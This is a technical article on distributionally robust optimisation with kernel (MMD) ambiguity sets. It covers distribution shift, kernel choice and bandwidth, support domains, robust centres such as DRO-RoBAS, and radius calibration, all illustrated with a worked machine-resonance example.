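# Distributionally robust optimisation with kernel ambiguity sets, and protection against distribution shift

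## Distribution shift, worst-case decisions and kernel distances between distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain. Ordinary optimisation under uncertainty minimises the average loss under one probability distribution. DRO instead minimises the largest average loss across a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set. The approach has roots in statistics, operations research and control theory, and machine learning researchers have adopted it for models that must work on data unlike their training data.

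A robust decision depends on which distributions the ambiguity set contains. The set often consists of all distributions within a chosen distance of the distribution of the available data. In a kernel ambiguity set, that distance is calculated with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two outcomes are. If the chosen distance is larger than sampling error requires, the set also has room for distributions that differ from the one that generated the data. A decision that performs tolerably across the whole set then keeps some protection when circumstances change.

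### Why a low average loss on past data is not enough

Suppose a shop must decide each morning how much of a perishable product to stock. It can use its record of past demand to calculate the average loss that any stock level would have produced. The obvious choice is the level with the lowest average loss. Machine learning researchers call this method empirical risk minimisation, and operations researchers call it sample average approximation.

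This can go wrong even if demand never changes. Suppose that ten policies all have a true average cost of 100, and that the record gives an independent estimate of each with a standard error of 5. The lowest of the ten estimates will on average be about 92. The shop picks that policy expecting an average cost of about 92, but its actual average cost is 100. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) lists the names that different communities use for this effect, including the optimizer's curse and, in machine learning, overfitting. A longer record reduces the problem.

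A longer record does not fix the other failure, which is distribution shift. The data come from a source distribution P, the decision will be judged on a target distribution Q, and a distribution shift is any difference between the two. With a million mornings of data, the shop can estimate P almost exactly, but if Q differs from P, that estimate will still be wrong for Q.

*WILDS* (2020) is a benchmark of datasets with distribution shifts from real applications. Standard models trained to minimise average loss performed much worse on the shifted data than on data like the training data. However, the researchers chose these datasets for their large performance drops and left out others with real shifts on which performance held up. The benchmark therefore shows that shifts can do serious damage, but not how often they do.

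In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The brightness and contrast are different, but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. In a concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the correct answers change. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a hospital that revises its treatment protocols, so that the same patients have different outcomes. It adds that both shifts can happen at once, in which case a remedy designed for only one of them is not enough.

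Contamination means that the training data contain outliers. In Peter Huber's 1964 model, most of the data come from the true distribution and the rest from an arbitrary other one. For example, one station in a weather log might record temperatures in Fahrenheit while all the others use Celsius. The unusual data are in the training distribution P and the target distribution Q is clean, whereas in most other shifts the unusual data are in Q.

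Sometimes the environment is new, and there are no observations from Q. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization*, describe a seller who must set the stock of a new coffee product using the sales of similar coffees, and planners who must allocate resources to a new hospital using the records of other hospitals. Finally, in adversarial perturbations, someone alters the inputs on purpose, as when a sender of junk mail misspells words to get past a filter. Each change may be tiny, but the sender chooses it to exploit the filter's weaknesses.

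DRO can treat different kinds of distribution shift alike. *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhu, Diehl and colleagues, 2020) describes covariate shift, adversarial attacks and the move from simulation to reality as mismatches between the training and test distributions. This is convenient because one need not know in advance which kind of shift will occur, but it is also wasteful, since an ambiguity set defined only by distance from P includes harmless shifts along with harmful ones.

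### The min-max problem

Write θ for the decision, ξ for the uncertain outcome and ℓ(θ, ξ) for the loss that results. Average-case optimisation, known in operations research as stochastic programming, solves

minimise over θ:  E_P[ℓ(θ, ξ)],

where E_P is the average over outcomes from P. Worst-case robust optimisation, which Kuhn and colleagues trace to a proposal by Soyster in 1973, drops the probabilities altogether and solves

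minimise over θ:  the largest value of ℓ(θ, ξ) over all possible outcomes ξ.

The robust version needs only a list of what could happen. The trouble is that an outcome with a chance of one in a billion then counts as much as one that happens every day, and the resulting decisions can be too cautious to be of use. DRO sits in between. With 𝒦 for the ambiguity set, it solves

minimise over θ:  the largest value of E_R[ℓ(θ, ξ)] over all distributions R in 𝒦.

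This is the min-max problem, and the inner maximum is the worst-case risk of the decision θ. Both older problems are special cases. If 𝒦 contains only P, this is the average-case problem. If 𝒦 contains every distribution on the possible outcomes, the worst distribution puts all its mass on the worst outcome, and the problem is ordinary robust optimisation.

Solving the min-max problem gives a guarantee for the target distribution Q. If Q is in 𝒦, then the expected loss under Q is at most the worst-case risk, because the largest value over a set is at least as large as the value at any member. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Generalization in Kernel Methods* (Staib and Jegelka, 2019) shows that, for finite data, if 𝒦 contains the distribution behind the data with probability 1 − δ, then the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The harder tasks are ensuring that 𝒦 contains Q, keeping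 𝒦 small enough for the bound to be useful, and computing the maximum.

Distributionally robust optimisation judges a decision by the worst distribution in the ambiguity set, rather than by an average over the set. To justify this, Kuhn and colleagues point to evidence about how people choose. In the Ellsberg paradox, a thought experiment from 1961, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even when the odds on the second could be as good or better. Economists have built a theory of choice on this, in which people maximise their worst-case expected utility. This is a rather weak justification, since the fact that many people prefer known odds does not show that they are right to. Where failure would be serious, a better argument is the guarantee that the expected loss will be no higher than the worst-case value under any distribution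 in the set.

### A running example

Let ξ be the speed of a machine in standardised units, and suppose that the machine has a resonance near ξ = 3, where it shakes itself to pieces. The loss is

f(ξ) = 10·exp(−(ξ − 3)²/2).

It equals 10 at ξ = 3, falls to about 6.1 at 2 and at 4, and is about 0.1 at 0, where the machine usually runs. The machine's design is fixed, so there is no θ to choose and only the maximum over distributions matters. In the past the speed followed P = N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The machine then moves to a new site, where the speed follows Q = N(0.5, 1).

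The expected losses follow from one formula. If ξ has the distribution N(m, s²), the average of exp(−(ξ − c)²/2) is

exp(−(m − c)² / (2(1 + s²))) / √(1 + s²).

It is the one-dimensional case of an entry in a table of such averages that Muandet, Dinuzzo and colleagues (2012), in *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines*, compiled. With c = 3 and s = 1 it gives

E_P[f] = 10·exp(−9/4)/√2 ≈ 0.745 and E_Q[f] = 10·exp(−6.25/4)/√2 ≈ 1.482.

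Shifting the mean by half a standard deviation has nearly doubled the expected loss. The failure region lies in the tail of P, and a small shift of a bell curve changes its tail a lot. At ξ = 3, the density of Q is about four times that of P. Average-case optimisation gives a risk of 0.75, about half the true value of 1.48. Worst-case robust optimisation gives 10, the loss at the resonance, which is nearly seven times the true value. A good ambiguity set should give a figure above 1.48 but well below 10.

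### From a similarity score to a distance between distributions

This requires a measure of how far Q is from P. Their means differ by 0.5, but two distributions can have the same mean and very different spreads. One could also compare the averages of ξ², then of ξ³, and so on, making the list of averages longer each time. Kernel methods replace the list with a function whose values are averages, and the resulting distance takes little computation.

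A kernel k(x, y) is a similarity score for two outcomes. The Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)),

where the bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. With σ = 1, the value in the running example, two equal outcomes score 1, outcomes one unit apart score 0.61, and outcomes three units apart score 0.01. A kernel must be symmetric, and it must be positive definite: for any points x₁, …, xₙ and any weights a₁, …, aₙ, the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i, j is never negative. The second condition looks technical, but it has a plain purpose. That sum is about to serve as a squared length.

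Fix one argument of the kernel at x and let the other vary. The result is a function, written k(x, ·), and for the Gaussian kernel it is a bump with its centre at x. Now form weighted sums of such bumps,

g = a₁k(x₁, ·) + … + aₙk(xₙ, ·).

All these functions, together with the limits of sequences of them, make up the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k. A Hilbert space may have infinitely many dimensions, but lengths and angles work as they do in ordinary geometry. An inner product, which generalises the dot product, defines these lengths and angles. The inner product of two bumps is the kernel value, ⟨k(x, ·), k(y, ·)⟩ = k(x, y), and multiplying out gives the inner product of sums of bumps. The squared length, or squared norm, of g is therefore the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs (i, j).

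From this rule follows the reproducing property:

⟨g, k(x, ·)⟩ = a₁k(x₁, x) + … + aₙk(xₙ, x) = g(x).

The value of a function g at a point x is the inner product of g with the bump at x. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two norms, so |g(x)| is at most ‖g‖·√k(x, x), and a function with a small norm cannot have a high peak anywhere. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016), a long review of the subject, describes the functions of an RKHS as smooth in this sense.

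The norm also grows when a function changes quickly. A single Gaussian bump has height 1 and norm 1. Subtracting a second bump centred 0.1 away gives a function that swings from positive to negative with a height of only 0.06 but a norm of 0.1. Scaled up to height 1, this function would have a norm of about 1.65. The loss f in the running example is an easy case because it is ten times the bump at 3, so ‖f‖ = 10·√k(3, 3) = 10.

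The same device that turns points into functions also works for distributions. The kernel mean embedding of P, written μ_P, is the average of the bumps k(x, ·) over outcomes x from P. For a dataset it is a heap of bumps, one on each data point, divided by their number, and it looks much like a smoothed histogram. For P = N(0, 1) the formula above gives μ_P(y) = exp(−y²/4)/√2, a wide bump around 0. The embedding is useful because averaging commutes with the inner product. For every function g in the RKHS,

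E_P[g] = ⟨g, μ_P⟩.

An expected loss, which is an integral over all outcomes, can now be written as an inner product of two points in the same space, one for the loss and one for the distribution. In the example, E_P[f] = ⟨10·k(3, ·), μ_P⟩ = 10·μ_P(3) = 0.745, as before.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two embeddings, MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖. For some kernels, the Gaussian among them, it is zero only if P and Q are the same distribution. Multiplying out the square gives

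MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent draws from P, and Y and Y′ independent draws from Q. The first two terms are the average similarity of two draws from the same distribution, and the last compares draws across the two. If draws from P resemble each other more than they resemble draws from Q, the distance is large. With samples in place of known distributions, one replaces each expectation with an average over pairs of data points, and no density has to be estimated at any stage.

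For the running example, X − X′ has the distribution N(0, 2), so the formula with m = c = 0 and s² = 2 gives 1/√3 ≈ 0.5774 for each of the first two terms. X − Y has the distribution N(−0.5, 2), which gives exp(−0.25/6)/√3 ≈ 0.5538. Hence MMD² ≈ 2·(0.5774 − 0.5538) ≈ 0.0471, and MMD(P, Q) ≈ 0.217. For comparison, no two distributions can be further apart than √2 ≈ 1.41, because the Gaussian kernel lies between 0 and 1 and so the three-term formula cannot exceed 2.

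There is another way to read the same number, and it explains the name. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define the MMD as the largest difference in expectation over functions in the unit ball of the RKHS:

MMD(P, Q) = the largest value of E_P[g] − E_Q[g] over all g with ‖g‖ ≤ 1.

The two definitions agree because E_P[g] − E_Q[g] = ⟨g, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. Among functions g of length at most 1, this inner product is largest when g has length 1 and points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q, where it equals the length of μ_P − μ_Q. The maximising function is called the witness function because it shows where the two distributions differ most.

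Distances of this form, which take the largest difference in expectation over a class of test functions, are called integral probability metrics. The class of functions with slope at most 1 gives the Wasserstein distance, and the class of functions with values between −1 and 1 gives the total variation distance.

The definition also ties the distance directly to losses. Any loss f in the RKHS, divided by its norm, is one of the test functions, so that

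|E_Q[f] − E_P[f]| ≤ ‖f‖·MMD(P, Q).

In the example, the right-hand side is 10 × 0.217 = 2.17, and the actual difference is 0.74, well below the bound. The inequality would be tight if the loss had the shape of the witness function for this pair, which peaks near 1.7 and has a trough near −1.2, but the loss is a single bump at 3.

### The MMD ball

A kernel ambiguity set contains all distributions whose embeddings lie in some chosen convex set in the RKHS. Usually this is a ball. The MMD ball with centre P₀ and radius ε is

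𝒦 = {R : MMD(R, P₀) ≤ ε},

where R runs over the probability distributions on the support domain, that is, the outcomes on which the worst case may place mass. In practice P₀ is usually the empirical distribution, which gives each of N data points a weight of 1/N. In the running example P is known and can itself be the centre. A ball of radius 0.20 around P then leaves Q out, and one of radius 0.22 takes it in.

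A ball around P that is large enough to include Q also contains many other distributions. The distribution N(−0.5, 1) is exactly as far from P as Q is, but it moves the speed away from the resonance, and the expected loss under it is only 0.33. A contaminated version of P, with 82% of the mass distributed as P and the other 18% on the point 3, is also at an MMD of about 0.217 from P. Its expected loss is about 2.43, well above the 1.48 under Q. A decision that protects against every distribution in the ball must therefore protect against this mixture too, whether or not anything like it could occur.

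| Quantity in the running example | Value |
|---|---|
| Expected loss under P = N(0, 1) | 0.745 |
| Expected loss under Q = N(0.5, 1) | 1.482 |
| Largest loss at a single outcome (ξ = 3) | 10 |
| RKHS norm of the loss | 10 |
| MMD between P and Q | 0.217 |

### Origins

The inner maximum is much older than DRO. Zhu and colleagues trace it back at least to Thomas Stieltjes and the problem of moments, which asks how large an expectation can be when only some averages of the distribution are known. In 1958 Herbert Scarf turned the question into a method for making decisions, with a study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Interest revived in the 2000s, and Kuhn and colleagues credit Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye's 2010 paper on worst-case expected loss under bounds on moments, among other works, with starting modern DRO. Very different distributions can share the same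 mean and variance, so a set defined by these moments keeps implausible members however much data comes in. Researchers therefore turned to balls around the empirical distribution, which can shrink as data accumulate, and at first measured them with statistical divergences or the Wasserstein distance. Staib and Jegelka introduced the MMD ball in 2019. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues extended the idea from balls to general convex sets in the RKHS, and showed that the older sets with a fixed mean and variance are a special case, with a polynomial kernel and a radius of zero. The choice of distance is still in dispute. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes* (2026) argues that a ball in a general-purpose distance may guard against changes that barely affect the relevant losses, and proposes measuring a distribution's distance from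 the data by how much it changes the losses of the available decisions.

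## Choosing the kernel, the support and the centre of the set

The kernel determines which distributions are close together, so a radius has no meaning without one. If two distributions have the same embedding, every ball that contains one also contains the other. A coarse kernel therefore protects a decision against many shifts that are of no concern, which makes the decision more cautious than it needs to be.

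### From linear kernels to characteristic kernels

With the linear kernel, k(x, y) = xy, the embedding of a distribution is a straight line whose slope is the mean, and the MMD between two distributions is the difference between their means. Zhu and colleagues use this kernel to compare N(0, 1) with N(0, v²). The distance is zero for every v, so even the smallest ball around N(0, 1) contains every normal distribution with mean zero.

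In the running example, this makes the worst-case expected loss large. Suppose the speed can lie anywhere between −5 and 5. A distribution with 5/8 of its mass on 3 and 3/8 on −5 has mean zero, so it belongs to the set even at radius zero. Its expected loss is 6.25, more than eight times the expected loss under P.

Polynomial kernels take more moments into account. For degree 2, multiplying out gives (1 + xy)² = 1 + 2xy + x²y², and hence

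MMD²(P, R) = 2·(difference in E[ξ])² + (difference in E[ξ²])².

At radius zero both differences must be zero, so this kernel reproduces the older sets with a fixed mean and variance. A polynomial kernel of degree p fixes the first p moments in the same way. With the mean fixed at 0 and the variance at 1, the worst-case risk in the running example drops to about 1.27. The worst distribution puts 16% of its mass near 2.28 and the rest near −0.44. The bound of 1.27 is much tighter than 6.25, but it is below the true risk of 1.48 at the new site, because Q has a mean of 0.5 and lies outside the set. A larger radius would include Q. Even at radius zero, the set contains every distribution with the same first two moments as P, however different it is otherwise.

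A kernel is called characteristic if, like the Gaussian, it gives no two distributions the same embedding. Muandet and colleagues list the Laplacian kernel as another example. A kernel is universal if functions in its RKHS can approximate any continuous function on the support domain as closely as desired. Every universal kernel is characteristic, because if two distributions differ, some continuous function has different averages under them, and so does any close enough approximation to that function. *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) shows that universality is the stronger property, because it requires different embeddings even for signed measures, which can assign negative mass.

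Universality is also useful in DRO because real losses seldom belong to the RKHS of a convenient kernel, but functions in a universal RKHS can approximate any continuous loss. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such a space is large enough for DRO, and they warn against using a larger one. If the function space contains every bounded function, the MMD becomes the total variation distance, and the reformulation that makes the worst-case problem solvable just returns the original problem.

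*Kernel Distribution Embeddings* (2016) shows that, on a closed and bounded domain with a continuous characteristic kernel, the MMD between a sequence of distributions and P tends to zero exactly when the average of every continuous function under the sequence tends to its average under P. This result only concerns limits, so at any particular radius two very different distributions can still be close in MMD, depending largely on the bandwidth.

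### The bandwidth

The table gives the distance from P = N(0, 1) to two shifted distributions for three bandwidths σ of the Gaussian kernel. The last column gives the root-mean-square distance between P and a sample of 100 draws from it. Any radius has to cover this distance before it can cover a shift.

| Bandwidth σ | To N(0.5, 1), a moved mean | To N(0, 1.5²), a wider spread | To 100 draws from P |
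|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.083 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 0.217 | 0.183 | 0.065 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

When σ is too large, the kernel is almost flat over the range of the data, and the MMD barely distinguishes between different distributions. It is close to the difference in means divided by σ, which is 0.05 at σ = 10. A change in spread has little effect on it, and the distance to N(0, 1.5²) is no larger than the sampling noise. The Gaussian kernel is still characteristic, but in practice it behaves like the linear kernel. At σ = 10, the smallest ball that contains Q also contains a mixture of 26% P, 37% on the point 3 and 37% on the point −3, which has an expected loss of 3.9. At σ = 1, no distribution in the smallest ball that contains Q has an expected loss above 0.745 + 10 × 0.217 = 2.92.

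When σ is too small, every new point looks equally far away. At σ = 0.1, two speeds 0.5 apart have a similarity of 0.000004, and two speeds 5 apart have a similarity of effectively zero. The MMD between two point masses is √(2 − 2k(x, y)), so it is about 1.41 in both cases. Moving a reading slightly therefore uses as much of the radius as moving it to the other end of the range. Both shifts in the table are also smaller than the sampling noise.

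The bandwidth changes the RKHS norm of the loss as well. For the loss in the running example,

‖f‖² = 100 / (σ·√(2 − σ²)),

which gives a norm of 10 at σ = 1 and of 26.6 at σ = 0.1. As σ approaches √2 the norm grows without limit, and for wider kernels f is too narrow a bump to belong to the RKHS at all. Bounds that multiply the radius by the norm of the loss then no longer apply, although the worst-case risk itself is still finite.

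With many variables, a poor choice does far more damage. Suppose that each of d independent normal variables has standard deviation s, and that the mean moves by a distance m. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) derives the approximation

MMD² ≈ m² / (σ²·(1 + 2s²/σ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

For m = 0.5 and s = σ = 1, this gives an MMD of about 0.22 in one dimension and 0.001 in twenty. If σ grows in proportion to √d, the squared MMD shrinks only as 1/d. In twenty dimensions, increasing σ from 1 to 6.3 raises the MMD from 0.001 to 0.06.

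Most users avoid choosing σ themselves by using the median heuristic, which sets it to the median distance between pairs of data points. For P = N(0, 1) the median is about 0.95, close to the value of 1 in the running example, and in twenty dimensions it is about 6.3, so the heuristic gets the scale right. *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic* (Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa, 2017) calls it a safe choice in many circumstances, but adds that little theory explains why. The heuristic neither maximises the power of a test to tell two distributions apart nor minimises the worst-case risk. It uses only the spread of the data, so it would give the same σ for a loss with a sharp peak as for one that hardly varies.

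Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, measured how the choice of kernel affects which changes the MMD detects. They used neural networks to turn music, audio and images into vectors, made a known change to one of two samples of 780 vectors, and tested whether the MMD could tell the samples apart. With a Gaussian kernel and the median heuristic, the test detected a shift in the mean in every run. It detected a rotation of the data about its mean, which leaves the total variance unchanged, in at most 4 runs out of 20. Reducing σ² to between 5% and 10% of the median squared distance raised this to at least 18 out of 20 for music and audio. At 1%, the test missed most shifts in the mean. The cubic kernel that is standard for evaluating generated images did worse than the Gaussian because it also missed most contractions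 of the data towards the mean.

An ambiguity set can protect against a shift that a statistical test with the same kernel would miss, because a ball wide enough to cover the sampling error will usually include the rotated distributions already. The decision is also protected against every other change that barely alters the kernel distance, whether or not it is plausible. Someone who knows which changes are plausible should therefore choose a bandwidth that separates them from the implausible ones, and treat the median heuristic as a starting point.

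### The largest useful radius

The MMD is at most √2 ≈ 1.41 for every kernel that, like the Gaussian, is never negative and satisfies k(x, x) = 1, because its values lie between 0 and 1. At a radius of √2 the ball contains every distribution on the support domain, and the method becomes ordinary worst-case optimisation. Zhu and colleagues state a looser bound of 2, arguing that each embedding has a length of at most 1, so the distance between two of them is at most 1 + 1. A distance of 2 would require the embeddings to point in opposite directions, but with a nonnegative kernel they are never more than a right angle apart. If a kernel takes negative values, the MMD can reach 2. With k(x, y) = cos(x − y), for example, the point masses at 0 and π are at a distance of 2.

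The worst-case risk usually reaches its maximum at a smaller radius. In the running example, the point mass at the resonance is 1.195 away from P. A ball of radius 1.20 therefore gives a worst-case risk of 10, and a larger radius does not increase it. The radius of 0.5 that Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments is large on this scale.

### The support domain

The support domain is a second control on conservatism. An ambiguity set defined by a φ-divergence (such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence) around the empirical distribution leaves no support to choose because, as Staib and Jegelka point out, it contains only reweightings of the observed data points. An MMD ball can also contain distributions that place mass on unobserved outcomes, so the modeller has to decide which outcomes are possible.

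If a governor keeps the speed of the machine in the running example below 2, the largest loss is 6.07 instead of 10, whatever the radius. Such a limit is valuable because it removes distributions that no choice of kernel or radius would remove. But a false limit can make the certificate wrong, and increasing the radius will not repair it. If the designer assumes that the speed never exceeds 1, the worst-case risk cannot be higher than 1.35, the loss at that speed. Under Q, however, 31% of the speeds are above 1 and the expected loss is 1.48.

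Test data outside the support domain may also have caused the bound to fail in an experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They solved a least-squares problem with one uncertain number ξ, using ten data points from [−0.5, 0.5], a support domain of [−1, 1] and a radius of 0.5. They then widened the range of the test data step by step up to [−2.5, 2.5]. The loss began to exceed the computed bound when the test range reached about [−1.25, 1.25]. They attribute this to the MMD, which passed the radius of 0.5 at about the same point. But by then the test data also extended beyond the support domain, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

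The domain in their experiment with handwritten digits is arguably too large. It contains every image that differs from a training image by at most 0.5 in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A uniformly grey image with every pixel at 0.5 is that close to every training image, whether the digit is a zero or a one. The worst case can therefore include images with no correct label.

If the domain is unbounded and the loss grows without limit, the worst-case risk can be infinite at any positive radius. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains that this happens because the ball always includes distributions that place a little mass arbitrarily far away.

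### Other shapes

With a universal kernel, several of the convex sets that Zhu and colleagues allow in place of a ball give older methods, as listed below.

| Set of embeddings | Distributions in the ambiguity set | What the method becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The centre alone | Only the empirical distribution | Average-case optimisation |
| Ball | All within MMD ε of the centre | MMD-based DRO |
| Polytope with the embedded data points as corners | All reweightings of the data points | Minimising the largest loss at any data point |
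| Minkowski sum of that polytope and a ball | All within MMD ε of some reweighting | The same, with a margin of ε |
| Weighted average of the centre and a second set | A fixed share from the centre, the rest from the second set | DRO with contaminated data |
| Balls for several kernels at once | All that lie in every one of the balls | DRO with a smaller set than any one ball |
| The whole RKHS | Every distribution on the support domain | Worst-case robust optimisation |

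The Minkowski sum of two sets consists of all sums of one element from each. The polytope has no radius, and it can be a harsh choice because a single outlier determines the result. Zhu and colleagues show that a basic form of support vector machine, a standard machine learning method, solves the robust problem with this set. Using several kernels avoids having to choose a single bandwidth. A wide kernel can limit how far the mean moves while a narrower one limits changes of shape, each with its own radius.

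### Why the centre matters

To contain the target distribution Q, a ball needs a radius of at least the distance from its centre to Q. A centre farther from Q therefore requires a larger radius, which enlarges the ball in every direction.

Suppose a faulty sensor in the running example recorded 20% of the speeds as −3, whatever they really were. Three obvious centres are the data as recorded, the model N(θ, 1) fitted by maximum likelihood, and the model N(θ, 1) with the smallest MMD to the data. Maximum likelihood sets θ to the average of the data, −0.6, while minimising the MMD gives θ of about −0.18. The table compares these centres with the true source distribution, ignoring sampling error. The last column is the expected loss at the centre plus the radius times the norm of the loss, which is an upper bound on the expected loss anywhere in the ball.

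| Centre | Radius needed to reach Q | Upper limit on the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| True source distribution, N(0, 1) | 0.22 | 2.9 |
| Model with the smallest MMD, N(−0.18, 1) | 0.29 | 3.5 |
| Data as recorded | 0.33 | 3.9 |
| Model fitted to the average, N(−0.6, 1) | 0.46 | 4.9 |

The two fitted models react differently because a bounded kernel limits the influence of outliers. If the faulty readings were at −10 instead of −3, the average would move to −2, but the model with the smallest MMD would return almost to 0. At that distance, the outliers have almost no similarity to any model that fits the rest of the data, so they barely affect the estimate.

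### A robust centre: DRO-RoBAS

In *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025) use this property to build a method called DRO with Robust Bayesian Ambiguity Sets, or DRO-RoBAS. The decision maker has some data and a family of models P_θ, such as all normal distributions. The model is misspecified if no value of θ gives the true distribution. Earlier Bayesian versions of DRO put a Kullback–Leibler ball around a distribution derived from the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and that posterior can be very inaccurate under misspecification.

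DRO-RoBAS places the uncertainty on the distribution of the data instead of on θ. In its simplest form, with no prior information, it works like this:

1. Draw random weights for the data points. They are nonnegative and sum to one, and all such combinations are equally likely.
2. Find the θ for which P_θ has the smallest MMD to the reweighted data.
3. Repeat many times. The resulting values of θ form the nonparametric posterior.
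4. Average the fitted distributions P_θ over these values. This average is the predictive distribution, and it becomes the centre P₀ of an MMD ball.

For a bounded kernel, and subject to a mild condition that ensures a best-fitting θ exists, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

MMD(P, P₀) ≤ (the smallest value of MMD(P, P_θ) over all θ) + C_n.

The first term is the error of the model family and does not shrink with more data. The second falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations. If the radius is at least as large as the right-hand side, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the expected loss under P, again with probability at least 1 − δ. They show that if a fraction η of the data is contamination and the clean distribution belongs to the model family, the distance from P₀ to the clean distribution is at most 4η + 2C_n.

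These bounds are of little use with small samples. For a Gaussian kernel and δ = 0.05, the expressions in the proof give C_n ≈ 0.97 with 100 observations and 2.14 with 20. The largest possible distance is √2, so the guarantee is trivial with 20 observations. Reducing C_n to 0.1 takes roughly 9,500 observations. The error of the model family is also unknown in practice. Dellaporta and colleagues compared results across a range of radii in their experiments.

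They illustrate the idea with a normal model and data that contain 20% outliers. They measure the distance from the centre to the true distribution and to a "pathological" distribution whose mean is too large. For DRO-RoBAS the distances are 0.55 and 0.65, so as the radius grows, the ball includes the true distribution first. With the ordinary Bayesian predictive distribution and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the values are 0.38 and 0.18, so the set includes the pathological distribution long before the true one. The margin for DRO-RoBAS is small, however, and the radius is large. A ball of radius 0.55 contains every distribution that keeps 62% of the centre's mass in place and puts the other 38% anywhere.

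In the first set of experiments, a newsvendor pays 8 for each unit of unmet demand and 3 for each unit left over. Each of the 100 repetitions used 20 observations of demand. In one test, demand was near 10 half the time and near 60 the other half, while the model was a single normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5. The ordinary posterior settles near 35, between the peaks, where demand almost never falls. A newsvendor who relied on it would order about 38 units, at an average cost of about 130. The best order is 59 units, at an average cost of about 86. The DRO-RoBAS posterior had two peaks, even though each model has only one, and the method did much better than the earlier Bayesian methods.

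However, DRO-RoBAS did not clearly beat a plain MMD ball around the data. With one product, the plain ball had a slightly lower average cost at most radii below 1, but DRO-RoBAS had a lower variance. With five products, the plain ball had both a lower average cost and a lower variance. This is unsurprising, because the plain ball does not rely on a model that could be wrong.

DRO-RoBAS has an advantage when the training data contain outliers and the test data do not. In another newsvendor test, normal demand had a mean of 25 and the outliers were near 75. With no outliers, DRO-BAS, an earlier method by Dellaporta and colleagues, did best. With 10% or 20% outliers, DRO-RoBAS had the best trade-off between the average and the variance of the cost. The other problem was to divide a portfolio among five assets using 100 observations, with outliers in the returns of three assets. The outliers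 did not affect DRO-RoBAS. With 10% outliers, the plain MMD ball did worse than DRO-RoBAS at radii below 0.2 and about as well at larger radii. The gap was wider with 20% outliers. A larger radius can thus compensate for a poor centre, as the sensor example suggests, but it also includes distributions that a better centre would have excluded.

DRO-RoBAS is slow. In the newsvendor test with two peaks, it took about 275 seconds to solve each problem, compared with about 2 seconds for the plain MMD ball. It also still needs a bandwidth, which Dellaporta and colleagues set with the median heuristic. Jacobs, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference Through Robust Optimal Transport*, tested the same kind of MMD-based posterior on a standard benchmark and found that small changes in the bandwidth greatly affected its resistance to outliers. They were promoting a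 rival method, but the finding fits the kernel's behaviour, because with a wide enough bandwidth the MMD compares little more than means, and outliers regain their influence.

A robust centre also assumes that the outliers are errors. Suppose 20% of the readings in the running example are at 3 and are real. The expected loss is then 2.6, nearly all of it from those readings. An empirical centre keeps them, but a model fitted by MMD gives them little weight, so the radius must be large enough for the set to include distributions with 20% of their mass at 3.

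## Setting the radius to cover sampling error

The ball needs a positive radius even if the distribution does not shift between data collection and the decision. It is centred on the empirical distribution of N observations, which never quite matches the source distribution P, and it must contain P. The part of the radius that covers this gap is the sampling radius, ε_N. It can be calculated from the sample size, an upper bound on the kernel and an acceptable probability of failure.

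### One event that covers every decision

Let 𝒦 be the ball of radius ε_N around the data, and suppose that it contains P with probability at least 1 − δ. The coverage guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ the largest value of E_R[ℓ(θ, ξ)] over all R in 𝒦, for every decision θ at once.

By the argument in the first section, whenever P is in 𝒦, the maximum expected loss over 𝒦 is at least the expected loss under P. Whether P is in 𝒦 does not depend on θ, so the bound also holds for a decision chosen after seeing the data, such as the one with the lowest worst-case risk. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a tutorial, makes the same point about sets built with the Wasserstein distance.

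An ordinary confidence bound does not have this property. The shop in the earlier example has ten policies, each with a true average cost of 100 and an independent estimate with a standard error of 5. A 95% upper bound for any one policy is its estimate plus 8.2. The shop picks the policy with the lowest estimate, and the bound for that policy is too low whenever the estimate is below 91.8. With ten policies, this happens 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%.

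### The concentration bound

For independent observations and a kernel with k(x, x) ≤ C, Tolstikhin, Sriperumbudur and Muandet (2016), in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the MMD between the data and P is at most

ε_N = √(C/N) + √(2C·log(1/δ)/N),

where log is the natural logarithm.

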